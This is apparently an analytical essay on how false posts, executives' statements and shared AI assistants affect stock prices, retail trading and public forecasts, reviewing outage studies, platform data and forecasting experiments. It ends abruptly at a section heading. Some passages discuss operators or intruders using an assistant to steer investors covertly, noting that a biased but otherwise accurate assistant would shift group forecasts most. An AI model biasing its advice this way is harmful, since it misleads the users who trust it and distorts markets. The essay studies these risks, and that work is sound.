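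On 9 January 2024 an intruder took control of the phone number linked to the SEC's account on X (formerly Twitter) and used the account to announce falsely that the agency had approved the first American exchange-traded funds that hold Bitcoin directly. Financial news services repeated the claim, and Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, or about 2%. About 15 minutes after the post, the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, wrote that someone had compromised the account. Bitcoin then fell by more than $2,000, to below its price before the post. The claim was easy to believe because traders expected a decision that week. The SEC approved the funds the next day.

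On 7 April 2025, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett gave a noncommittal answer in a television interview about a possible 90-day pause in tariffs. Accounts on X, none of them hacked, turned this into a headline that Trump was considering a pause. A widely followed account repeated it, the business channel CNBC read it out on air, and the news agency Reuters relayed it from CNBC. The S&P 500 had been down more than 4% earlier that morning, and within minutes of the headline it was up more than 3%. The White House called the report fake news, and most of the gain vanished within about half an hour.

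Two days later Trump actually announced a pause, and the index rose 9.5%. Traders were therefore right that such news mattered, but they misjudged the source of the false report. The size of such a move depends on how much the news would matter, how surprising it is and how far traders believe it, and hijacking an account affects only how far they believe it.

In the Associated Press and SEC cases, someone had taken over the account, while the tariff report seems closer to a shared error that grew as each outlet trusted the one before. A trader could not have told from the prices which kind it was. These three are also the cases people remember. Many other false posts have presumably not moved prices, and people have little reason to write about those.

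### The fall in technology shares on 14 September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of AI models on safety grounds. Sam Altman of OpenAI and other AI leaders backed the call. Technology shares fell when American markets opened on Monday. The Nasdaq Composite, which contains many of them, closed down 0.56% and the S&P 500 down 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). AI chipmakers fell further. Nvidia closed down 3.3%, Advanced Micro Devices 4%, and Micron and Sandisk about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

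Headlines in several countries blamed the executives, but Xinhua also lists other bad news from the same day: a jump in the 30-year government bond yield to 5.38%, the closure of a Saudi oil pipeline and an 88% chance, based on market prices, that the Fed would raise interest rates that Wednesday. A high inflation figure had come out on the Friday. Because the essay appeared on a weekend, Monday's first prices reflected two days of news, and nobody can pinpoint when traders learned of the essay.

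An event study of that one day would probably be inconclusive. Suppose Nvidia usually moves twice as much as the market and has a typical abnormal return of 2% a day, up or down. Its expected return that day would then be about −1% and its abnormal return about −2.3%. An abnormal return that large would occur by chance on roughly one day in four.

The best evidence for a link is how differently companies' shares moved. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose that morning while an index of chipmakers fell almost 6%. The analyst Gil Luria explained that a slowdown would hurt firms that sell data-centre equipment but save money for the firms that buy it. Higher interest rates and oil prices don't explain that split nearly as well. Xinhua's closing figures show a similar split, with technology shares down 1.67% and communication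 services, the sector that contains Alphabet and Meta, up 2.79%.

Even if the executives did cause the split, their personal influence may not have been the reason. Their companies are among the biggest users of computing power, so a call to slow down is also evidence about future chip orders. Luria doubted that it was strong evidence, because no laboratory had announced a halt to training. To measure how much the executives' statements usually move prices, researchers would need to study many of them, including those after which prices didn't change.

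### Why famous posts make the effect look larger

People hear about a post because the price moved, so the posts they hear about are a biased sample. Musk tweeted about Tesla on 621 days. Even if the tweets had no effect and the share price typically moved 3% a day, the largest move on those days would be nearly 10%, and a newspaper could attribute it to a tweet.

Studies that include all of an account's relevant posts find that few of them clearly move prices. Reuters (2025) reports that JPMorgan's analysts found clear currency moves after only 10% of the 126 posts on sensitive subjects Trump had published since winning re-election. A co-founder of the hedge fund Oraclum Capital describes a similar test in *Trump's posts aren't alpha* (The Spectator Australia, 2026), using posts from 2025 about tariffs and other policies. Share prices did not react about 90% of the time and sometimes moved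 in the unexpected direction, and the fund found no trading strategy that would reliably have made money.

That result comes from one firm's unpublished test, and it is narrower than it may seem, because a post can move the price without giving anyone a way to profit. The move may be over before anyone can trade, or nobody may be able to predict its direction. The columnist points out that many of the posts appeared while markets were closed, so prices had already adjusted by the time trading began.

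A tweet's effect depends as much on the state of the market as on who posts it. In Scharnowski's data, the volatility of the S&P 500 fund rose by about 59% in the first second after a tweet during early-morning and evening trading, but by less than 1% after tweets from the same account during the main session. Outside the main session, no dealer has to keep offering to buy and sell, and many seem to withdraw when a tweet appears. A shortage of willing traders may also partly explain why Dogecoin reacted more strongly than Bitcoin to Musk, since its market was much smaller.

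How long a price move lasts is a rough guide to its cause. The falls after company mentions tended to reverse, as expected if the tweets contained little news, whereas the effect of the Fed tweets grew over the day and apparently influenced policy. But a move caused by real news can also reverse if the speaker withdraws the announcement two days later, which is what the investors with the 72-hour rule were worried about. And a mistaken price can last for months if the people who could correct it run out of money.

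### What carries over to an AI assistant

The hacked accounts are the closest parallel to the takeover of an assistant, because the intruders exploited trust that others had built over years. An assistant, like a social-media account, should also move prices more in thinly traded shares. In an earlier example, a small tilt in an assistant's recommendations brought an extra $10 million into a fund. That sum would be 0.2% of a day's trading in a share that trades $5 billion a day, but half of a day's trading in a share that trades $20 million.

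Traders' growing indifference to Trump's posts carries over less well to AI assistants. Traders could see every post and what happened next, so they soon learned which kinds to ignore. An assistant's user sees only a few answers about investments, often with no clear outcome for years, and so has much less to learn from.

An assistant's answers are private, so its users also have less reason to rush to buy before others do, and trading programs have no public post to react to. The users' orders would arrive over weeks, giving dealers time to find sellers, so the price should move less at any one moment than if everyone bought at once.

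However, a false claim that spreads slowly in private can also take longer to correct. A false public post attracts a public denial, which took minutes in the Associated Press and SEC cases. The White House can't deny a claim it has never seen, so a false statement made in thousands of private conversations may go unanswered for as long as the assistant keeps making it.

A gradual effect would also be very hard to measure. Suppose an assistant raises the price of a share by 2% over 60 trading days, and the share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 3% a day. A researcher would need about 1,060 similar episodes for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the whole 2% rise came in a single minute, one episode would be enough. A company could therefore influence prices for years without an ordinary event study detecting it.

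An assistant's answers can sometimes work like social-media posts. Grok replies to users publicly on X, where each reply has a time stamp, and people share screenshots of other assistants' answers. Such a screenshot can set off the same rush of trading as a post by Musk. Researchers can also use the date an operator changes an assistant as a starting point, but each user sees the changed answer only when they ask the question again.

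## Whether a shared assistant makes investors trade alike

When ChatGPT goes down, all its users lose the same source at once, and OpenAI publishes the times. Unlike an assistant's everyday influence, an outage has an exact start and end. If ChatGPT makes investors trade alike, they should trade less alike during an outage.

Xiaoxue He of Lancaster University studied 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours. They lasted from 16 minutes to a whole trading day, with an average of about 100 minutes. The study compares each share during an outage with the same share at the same time of day on the five previous trading days. On 20 March 2023, for example, ChatGPT went down at 12:41 p.m. in New York and was still down when the market closed, so the comparison is with the same hours on earlier afternoons. The final sample contains 2,340 shares that ordinary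 investors trade heavily.

Trade records do not show who placed an order, so He identifies ordinary, or retail, investors by the prices they get. Dealers often fill these investors' orders away from the exchanges, at a price a fraction of a cent better, so a purchase at $20.998 probably came from a retail investor.

During ChatGPT outages, retail trading volume fell by 5.6% and the number of retail trades by 6.3%. Some people apparently delayed their trades until ChatGPT came back, or dropped them. The outages look accidental. OpenAI's reports attribute 11 of them to causes such as software bugs and power failures. As a check, He reran the test as if each outage had happened a day earlier. The resulting falls in trading were small enough to be chance, but they were 43% and 58% as large as the real ones, so ChatGPT may not explain the whole drop.

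Several of the other results are about order imbalance, which is a group's buying minus its selling, divided by its total trading. If 60 investors buy and 40 sell, all in equal amounts, the imbalance is 20%. Others are about the main common factor, the pattern of joint movement that explains the most variation across shares. For returns, this is roughly the tendency of all shares to rise and fall together.

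| Measure | Change during outages | Significant at the one-in-twenty level? |
|---|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | Down 5.6% | Yes |
| Size of retail order imbalance (average 29%) | Up 0.5 points | No |
| Volatility of retail order imbalance | Up 1.3% | Yes |
| Share of market-wide return variation due to the main common factor | From 17.0% to 11.4% | Yes |
| Share of market-wide variation in retail order imbalance due to the main common factor | From 3.2% to 3.0% | No |
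| Market-level volatility | Down 27.5% | Yes |

He concludes that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer", and that it turns scattered individual mistakes into a risk that investors cannot diversify away.

### Trading less, or trading less alike

When retail investors herd, the imbalance between buyers and sellers should grow. The typical imbalance was no smaller during ChatGPT outages. Allowing for chance, the outages could have lowered it by at most about 0.2 percentage points, from an average of 29%. This was the study's most direct test of herding, and it found no effect from ChatGPT. It could have missed a small effect, because the balance between buyers and sellers is more erratic when there are fewer trades.

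The same arithmetic weakens one of the positive results. Retail order imbalance swung about 1.3% more during outages, which He takes as a sign that ChatGPT coordinates investors the rest of the time. But if trades were independent and equally likely to be buys or sells, having 6.3% fewer of them would alone make the imbalance swing about 3.3% more.

One result does suggest that investors trade more alike when ChatGPT is available. Within industries, the main common factor explained 2.5% of the variation in retail order imbalance when ChatGPT was working and 1.5% during outages. That drop is too large for the lower number of trades to explain. However, the effect is small and disappears when measured across the whole market.

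He also infers that investors disagreed more during outages, because three measures of unusual turnover rose. Turnover is an indirect sign of disagreement, since people who disagree about a share trade with one another, but shares also change hands because of news or because a fund needs cash. Retail investors were trading less at the time, so more disagreement among them can hardly have raised turnover. The measures may have risen because they compare a share's turnover with the market's, or because professionals traded more.

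The 27.5% fall in market-level volatility is large enough to raise doubts. Variance is the square of volatility, so nearly half the variance disappeared. It is hard to believe that ChatGPT caused nearly half of the market's joint movements in 2023 and 2024, when losing it reduced retail trading by only about 6%. Market-level movements are the same for all 2,340 shares, so the estimate rests on 21 outages and about 100 comparison days. The margin of error that He calculates allows for this and runs from about 9% to 46%. If markets happened to be calm during some of the outages, volatility and the common factor would both have fallen without any change in what investors believed.

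An outage may also remove people from the market without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 retail investors trade a share and six of them rely on ChatGPT. If those six stop trading during an outage, the market has fewer ChatGPT users, but nobody has formed a more independent opinion. To learn whether ChatGPT makes the six trade alike, researchers would need to know how they would have traded without it.

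Users could also have switched to Gemini or Claude during the outages. He points out that the true effect of AI would then be larger than the estimate. This is a fair reply to the objection that the effects are too small, but it does not rule out that the outages fell on calm days.

### The reversal after retail selling

Investors may trade alike because they have all understood something correctly. To test this, He checked whether prices stayed down after heavy retail selling or recovered. A recovery would suggest that the sellers had overreacted.

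When ChatGPT was working, prices kept falling for about 15 minutes after heavy retail selling but had risen three to five days later. During outages, prices tended instead to be lower a few days after heavy selling, as though the sellers had been right. He therefore interprets the usual fall and later rise as a shared overreaction that ChatGPT encourages.

Two further tests support this reading. The first deals with investors who sell because the price has just moved and others want to buy, and who may later gain or lose from doing so. He removed the selling that earlier orders and price changes could predict. The difference between outages and ordinary hours remained in the rest, and it became much clearer at three days. In the second test, the difference was smaller for companies with a lot of recent news. He suggests that ChatGPT has more material to draw on for these companies and so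 gives more varied answers. But these companies probably also attract more professional traders, who would correct a mistake sooner whatever ChatGPT told people.

A simple overreaction does not easily explain the size of these price moves. In a recovery, the price should rise roughly as much as it fell, but taken at face value, the rise over three days is about 16 times as large as the fall in the ten minutes after the selling. Part of the fall may have come during the selling, before the measurement starts, but the later rise could also have had another cause. If it did, the sellers made a mistake by selling before a rise, but they did not push the price to a wrong level.

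The results for buyers are the opposite. When ChatGPT was working, prices tended to rise after heavy retail buying and stay up, as they should if the buyers were well informed. The March 2026 paper reports no significant difference for buyers during outages. But the slides He presented in June show that prices three days after heavy buying were significantly lower if ChatGPT had been down, and this difference is statistically stronger than any of those for total selling. So ChatGPT may have made retail investors worse at selling and better at buying, which is much less alarming than shared overreaction.

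He also found that trading became cheaper during outages. The effective spread, roughly the extra cost of trading immediately, fell by 4.4%, and trades moved prices 15% less. Retail investors may be part of the reason. They usually trade slightly against overnight price changes, selling shares that have jumped and buying shares that have dropped, which makes it easier for others to trade. During outages they did this nearly six times as strongly. ChatGPT may therefore discourage people from betting against a recent price move. This is a more specific claim than saying it makes everyone think alike, and researchers can check it by asking assistants which shares to buy.

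### Other studies of lost access

Cheng, Lin and Zhao used the same kind of comparison in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (2025) and also found that retail volume fell when ChatGPT was down, but they concluded that ChatGPT helps people trade on information. According to Singapore Management University's account of the study, the evidence on price efficiency is preliminary and the effects may be more good than bad. It adds that the researchers could not see whether people used ChatGPT to choose trades, to digest information or for something unrelated to trading.

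Both studies use outages to judge whether the trading that ChatGPT encourages contains information, so their disagreement is a real conflict. He's results agree with those of Cheng and colleagues for buyers but not for sellers. Rerunning both studies on the same outages and shares, with the same measures, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test.

A third team looked at the direction of trades. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, retail trades began to line up with AI sentiment, which is roughly how favourably the AI judges a company. This alignment nearly vanished during ChatGPT outages. The researchers also found that ChatGPT's judgments predicted returns better than a specialised tool that many institutions use.

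ChatGPT could change which shares people buy without making retail trading more one-sided. Suppose 60 of 100 investors would have bought a share and 40 would have sold it. If a pessimistic assistant leads 20 of the buyers to sell instead, 40 buy and 60 sell. The imbalance is 20% in both cases, but in opposite directions. He's test of one-sidedness can therefore miss a large influence from a shared source.

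Even-Tov, Lourie and Nekrasov studied a temporary ban on ChatGPT in Italy, which lasted far longer than any outage. As He summarises their results, the shares within each investor's portfolio became more correlated with one another and the portfolios became more volatile, while performance did not change. Losing ChatGPT therefore left people less diversified. This does not contradict the claim that ChatGPT makes investors alike, because He is concerned with correlation between different investors.

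### Better diversified and more alike

In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) had data that the outage studies lacked on the questions investors asked, the answers they got and the trades they made afterwards. The data come from Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Customers started using it at different times, so Baldinger could compare the change in each new user's behaviour with the change among those who had not yet started.

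After people adopted the assistant, their investment in index funds relative to individual shares rose by 7.6 percentage points. Arpit Gupta, who supervises Baldinger's doctorate, reports in *Your Portfolio on AI* (2026) that this was about 23% of the earlier average, which implies a rise from about 33% to about 41% of new purchases. Gupta adds that the effect was still there nine months later. Baldinger also calculated return loss, the expected return that investors give up by diversifying too little for the risk they take. It fell by 43 basis points on average, or $430 a year on $100,000, and by 101 basis points for less diversified portfolios.

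When someone moves from a few favourite shares into an index fund, their portfolio becomes more diversified and more like the portfolios of everyone else who has done the same. In an invented example, each share's yearly return is the sum of a market movement, typically 20% up or down, and an unrelated movement of its own, typically 30% up or down. Each of 1,000 investors first holds a different share, and then they all switch to the same index fund.

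| | Each holds a different share | All hold the same fund |
|---|---|---|
| Typical yearly movement of one investor's portfolio | 36% | 20% |
| Correlation between two investors' returns | 0.31 | 1 |
| Typical yearly movement of the group's combined wealth | 20% | 20% |

Every investor is safer and any two are perfectly alike, but the group faces the same risk as before because the 1,000 investors together already owned the market. In the averaging formula, the correlation rises while each person's own error shrinks, and the two changes cancel out.

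The Baldinger and He results only seem to conflict, because the Baldinger study measured what people own after months of use, while the He study measured whether people trade the same way within minutes. A million people can safely own the same fund as long as they don't all sell it at the same time. Baldinger's main results don't show whether an assistant would tell them all to sell in a crash.

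Gupta reports that 54% of the assistant's recommendations went to one fund, Vanguard's VTI, which covers the whole American stock market and holds 16% of the assets in its category. Two randomly chosen recommendations would both name VTI at least 29% of the time. Gupta calls this tendency of models to keep giving the same advice "mode collapse". It is fairly harmless here because VTI buys every company roughly in proportion to its size, so money flowing into it does not favour any one of them. The same concentration on a small company's shares would be much more harmful.

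Users also acted on the advice surprisingly often. Within ten trading days, they had followed 36% of the answers that recommended buying something. Some would have bought it anyway, so this figure overstates the assistant's influence. A change to its system prompt gives a better indication. Mezzi rewrote the prompt in December 2025 to encourage recommendations of specific investments, then reversed the change in January. The proportion of answers that explicitly recommended buying rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. The proportion of purchases that went into funds rose by 8 percentage points, then fell by 8.

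This is evidence that an operator can change what investors buy by editing a few lines of instructions, although nobody has suggested that Mezzi did so to favour a security it owned. Gupta thinks it shows that people listen to the AI. The timing leaves some doubt, because many investors rearrange their portfolios for tax reasons at the end of the year and stop in January. Purchases also only returned to their earlier level, even though recommendations fell by nearly twice as much as they had risen.

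Mezzi's users may not behave like people who ask ChatGPT about shares. They chose a platform that shows the assistant all their accounts, and Gupta reports that people were more likely to follow answers that referred to their own holdings. Other personal details made no detectable difference. Fewer people may act on a chatbot's answers when it has no information about their portfolios.

### The answer depends on the question

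Assistants do not always recommend index funds. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily stock recommendations from several models. According to Altiorem's *AI managed household portfolios*, they began in August 2025, used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and asked for portfolios that would beat a market index. The models suggested undiversified portfolios of large companies, especially those whose shares had recently done well, and chose companies mainly by how much media attention they received. These portfolios did not reliably beat shares with similar characteristics.

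The results differ from Baldinger's largely because the questions were different. Someone who asks how to beat the market has ruled out index funds, which are designed to match it. Mezzi's users also asked about retirement, taxes and their existing holdings, and when they didn't mention a particular share, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds. An assistant could therefore make cautious savers more diversified while leading people who want to pick stocks to buy the same few famous companies.

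A preference for recent winners is worse than a random mistake, because its direction depends on what the market has just done. Suppose an assistant adds one-fifth of last year's return to its forecast for next year, although last year's return has no predictive value. Every user's forecast will be 6 percentage points too high after a year in which shares rose 30%, and 4 points too low after a 20% fall. These errors largely cancel over many years, so the assistant looks accurate on average, but it encourages people to buy when prices are already high and sell when they are low. This would fit He's finding that retail investors lean against overnight moves less when ChatGPT is working.

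Studies disagree on whether models extrapolate in this way. The portfolios that Carlin and colleagues collected fit the earlier evidence from simulated AI traders, but a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues found that language models preferred contrarian strategies, which bet against recent moves. Both studies found a preference for large companies. Anyone who wants to know how a particular assistant would influence the market has to test that assistant, and test it again when the operator changes it.

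People who describe their circumstances get more varied advice. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, had 32 models build portfolios for 64 invented investors with different attitudes to risk, home countries and levels of experience. The models, especially the larger ones, generally took these differences into account. But some also favoured shares from the investor's home country, as human investors do. That bias would push all the users in one country towards domestic shares.

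Users can also get different answers by asking for them. Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *The double-edged mind*, ran an experiment with 374 people who could use a chatbot, a search engine or neither before they invested. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it. They could also prompt it to confirm what they already wanted to believe, even when the chatbot was not biased. Such prompting keeps the views of optimists and pessimists different, which works against uniform trading, except in a boom, when most people want to hear the same thing.

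The best evidence on what people ask comes from China. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the 1.7 million queries mentioned earlier, which users sent in the first half of 2024. Users asked about a wide range of topics, and they asked more questions when companies published news. According to HEC Paris, many users began with broad questions, such as which shares were worth watching, and asked more specific ones later. Beginners are therefore probably the most exposed to identical answers, since a broad question gives the assistant little to adapt to.

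Shares that people often asked the AI about also had higher trading volume and wider gaps between buying and selling prices. On average, the more favourable the AI's answers about a share, the higher its abnormal return that day. The answers may have affected the price, or the reverse. In CUHK Business School's account, Fan Wu, one of the researchers, says the AI echoes existing sentiment instead of influencing trading independently. But Wu also accepts that users who trust the answers may act on them and together push the price up. Even if the AI only repeats existing sentiment, it can make investors more alike by spreading the mood of some to others who would not have known about it.

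### Herding in a laboratory

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a study from the Federal Reserve, tested whether AI models follow the crowd. Hansen and Lee repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 financial professionals traded an asset of unknown value. Each had a private clue about the value and could see what others had done. Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four models: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, one of Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova Pro.

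Following others can be sensible. Suppose the price is fixed, each person's clue is right 70% of the time, and two people have already bought because their clues were favorable. If a third person's clue is unfavorable, the three clues together still leave a 70% chance that the asset is worth buying. The third person therefore buys, and so does everyone after that, whatever their own clues, which is called an information cascade. If the first two clues were wrong, everyone makes the same mistake and the later buyers' clues stay private.

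The models mostly avoided following the crowd. They acted on their private clues in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the set-up, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Only 0% to 9% of the models' decisions were part of cascades, compared with about 20% of the professionals'. When the models did ignore their own clue, they tended to trade against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. They also found that the models gave too little weight to other people's trades, even when those trades contained useful information.

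This is compatible with He because the two studies use the word "herding" for different things. In the laboratory it means ignoring a private clue to follow others, and Hansen and Lee explicitly leave aside the risk that many people use the same model. The experimenters also gave each trader a separate clue. When a million people ask one assistant, its answer is the clue, and they all receive much the same one. If each person follows it 97% of the time, nearly all of them trade the same way, even though none is copying another.

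In one variation, the models did well when green meant that the asset was probably valuable and red meant that it probably was not. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, the models made very few sensible decisions. A shared weakness like this could make investors trade alike, because everyone using such a model would get bad advice at the same time if the information came in a misleading form. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle the colours correctly and have other weaknesses.

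Some evidence suggests that AI makes professional investors trade less alike. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* reports that the returns of AI-driven hedge funds moved together less than those of other funds. The funds' extra profits faded after 2017, so much of this evidence comes from before public chatbots existed. Hedge funds also have a strong reason to develop methods their rivals lack, while ChatGPT users rely on a tool anyone can use.

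### What account-level data would settle

The study by He used outages but had no data on conversations or accounts. Baldinger had both, and could observe what happened when the platform changed its instructions, but set out to measure diversification. Researchers could combine the two approaches by studying what users like Mezzi's do when ChatGPT or Gemini goes down. This would show directly whether people stop trading, switch to another assistant or make different choices, which He could only guess.

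To measure whether an assistant makes investors trade alike, researchers could compare investors who had asked it about a share with similar investors who had not. If 400 people trade a share in a week and each decides independently, with an even chance of buying or selling, the proportion of buyers will typically be within about 2.5 percentage points of 50%. If their decisions have a correlation of just 0.01, it will typically be within about 5.6 points. That correlation would be too weak to notice in any two people's accounts, but easy to detect over many shares and weeks.

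If a shared assistant makes investors trade alike, trades should be more correlated among people who asked it than among people who didn't, and that correlation should drop during outages. Researchers could then use prices over the following months to check whether the investors who traded alike had been right. They would also have to check that those who asked had not simply read the same news. An operator could solve this problem by randomly changing which of two equally suitable funds the assistant mentions first and measuring how many purchases change.

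The outages in He's study date from 2023 and 2024, when assistants had fewer users and people generally had to place their own trades. Robinhood now lets an AI agent trade in a separate account, and another broker, Public, lets customers give an agent standing instructions or connect Claude to their brokerage account, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants*. These brokers should be able to see both the instruction and the trade. Their customers may also trade more alike than people who read an answer and think it over, because an agent with standing instructions can place an order before the customer has had time to disagree.

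## Whether a shared assistant makes public forecasts alike

A question such as whether a company will announce a stock-market listing before July has a definite answer by a known date, so researchers can directly measure the errors of people and AI models. This is harder with share prices, which seldom show who was right. Because people use several assistants, the risk to a public forecast depends on whether different assistants make the same mistakes and whether people adopt those mistakes.

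### Whether assistants make the same mistakes

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, used 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The answers were all known by the end of 2025. Spiro asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of each event, then calculated the error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 70% therefore has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't.

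The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, or 0.77 on average. By the formula for the effective number of independent estimates, the three models were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent models. Spiro gives 1.3, but calculates it from a misstated formula. Even an unlimited number of models with this average correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.77, or about 1.3, independent models. The models may have learned some of the answers in training, so Spiro also calculated the average correlation without the 154 questions that all three had got right with near certainty, and it was 0.78.

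These correlations exaggerate how many mistakes the models share, because part of every error comes from the event's outcome. For example, imagine that each event has an even chance of happening, and two models' forecasts differ from 50% only by independent slips, typically of 20 percentage points. Both forecasts would usually be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86 even though their slips were unrelated. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among members of human crowds, but those figures come from earlier research on other questions. Human forecasters' errors on the same 568 questions would be a fairer comparison.

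A better sign of shared mistakes is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Over so many questions, an error that large can't be explained by unlucky outcomes.

Newer models also tend to agree with one another. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same research material on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. GPT-5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 gave probabilities close to those of Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 and an open OpenAI model with extra training in forecasting differed more.

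Two perfect forecasters would always agree, so agreement is not a fault in itself. To find out whether the models' differences were useful, Aitchison and colleagues tried every way of dividing five forecasts among the five models, with at most three from any one. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Removing Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each was a good substitute for the other. Removing Grok had the larger effect even though it was only the third most accurate model on its own. The study gives no margins of error, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

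An identity from statistics explains why a different model can be worth more than a slightly better one:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

Suppose an event happens after one model gave it a 60% chance and another gave it 80%. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 0.1 from their average of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01. Subtracting this from 0.10 gives 0.09, the squared error of the average forecast. If both models had given the same forecast, the distance would be zero and averaging would not have reduced the error.

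Discussion between models works similarly. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), forecasts improved when three different leading models reviewed one another's work, but not when three copies of one model did. More capable models may not be more independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors.

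### Whether forecasters moved towards the models

Spiro also looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when 179 of the Metaculus questions were open. For each question, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first after 1 February 2023. The community forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent predictions.

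The community had tended to move towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But news can push people and models in the same direction. If the community said 40%, the models said 70% and the event later happened, a rise to 50% might simply reflect the evidence that had come in. Spiro therefore estimated both influences together:

change in community forecast = constant + b₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + b₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

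The estimated pull towards the models, b₂, was 0.023. When the models were 10 points above the community, the community rose by about an extra 0.2 points. The range of uncertainty was −0.027 to 0.073, so the true pull could easily have been zero.

The pull could also have been real but gone undetected. If it was 0.023, the study had a 23% chance of detecting it. The study could reliably detect only a pull of about 0.063 or more. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect a pull of 0.023, but the usual calculation gives about 1,300.

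Metaculus forecasters are also unlikely to defer to a chatbot. Spiro measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The community scored 0.084 and the best of the three models scored 0.161. Forecasters that accurate had little reason to follow the models, and if a minority did so anyway, the median would hardly have changed.

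The timing is also a problem, because by early February 2023 ChatGPT had been available for about two months and the three models whose influence Spiro measured did not exist yet. The result is some evidence that ChatGPT did not quickly distort expert forecasts, but we can learn little from it about assistants that a billion people use.

In a third test, Spiro compared the average errors of human forecasters and AI models on five topics. Before ChatGPT's launch, the Metaculus community had overestimated the chance of technology events by 25 percentage points, and so did the models. Across the five topics, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.87, but it fell to −0.28 for questions that closed after the launch. The change may be due to chance, because there were only five topics and 60 later questions.

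Spiro suspects that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, an assistant would add less correlation between its users' forecasts than you would expect from its own errors, because many of them would have made the same mistake without it. It could still do harm by confirming the mistake for someone who would otherwise have asked a colleague and heard a different view.

### Why a more accurate assistant gets more weight

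The forecasters in Spiro's study could ignore the models because they were better at forecasting. Few people still forecast better than AI models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), several AI systems match superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally help them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are reasonable.

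Metaculus avoids the first problem by testing people and AI on the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Metaculus's ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI programs by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from zero. A team of all 274 programs finished 12 points behind the professionals, so combining all the AI forecasts worked less well than combining only the best ones. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI programs held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest.

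Most of these are specialised systems. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them.

A sensible user should give more weight to a better assistant. As in Morris and Shin's model, someone who cares only about accuracy weights each source by its precision, so a source with half the typical error gets four times the weight. For people who are typically 10 points off on their own, independently of the assistant, this gives:

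| Assistant's typical error | Best weight on it | Typical error of one user | Typical error of a very large group's average | Effect on that average if the assistant is 10 points off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 20% | 8.9 points | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 points | 50% | 7.1 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 5 points | 80% | 4.5 points | 4.0 points | 8.0 points |
| 2.5 points | 94% | 2.4 points | 2.4 points | 9.4 points |

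Every improvement in the assistant helps each user, but the group's average forecast is least accurate when the assistant is exactly as accurate as its users, because they then rely heavily on a source that is still often wrong. Beyond that point, improvements help the group too. In this example the group would be better off without the assistant, but only because its members' own errors are independent.

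The last column keeps rising as the assistant improves. Its 10-point mistakes become rarer, but each one moves the group's forecast almost as far as the assistant's own. A deliberate bias has the same effect, so an operator that wanted to steer public expectations would do best with an assistant that was otherwise accurate.

### What happens when people forecast with an assistant

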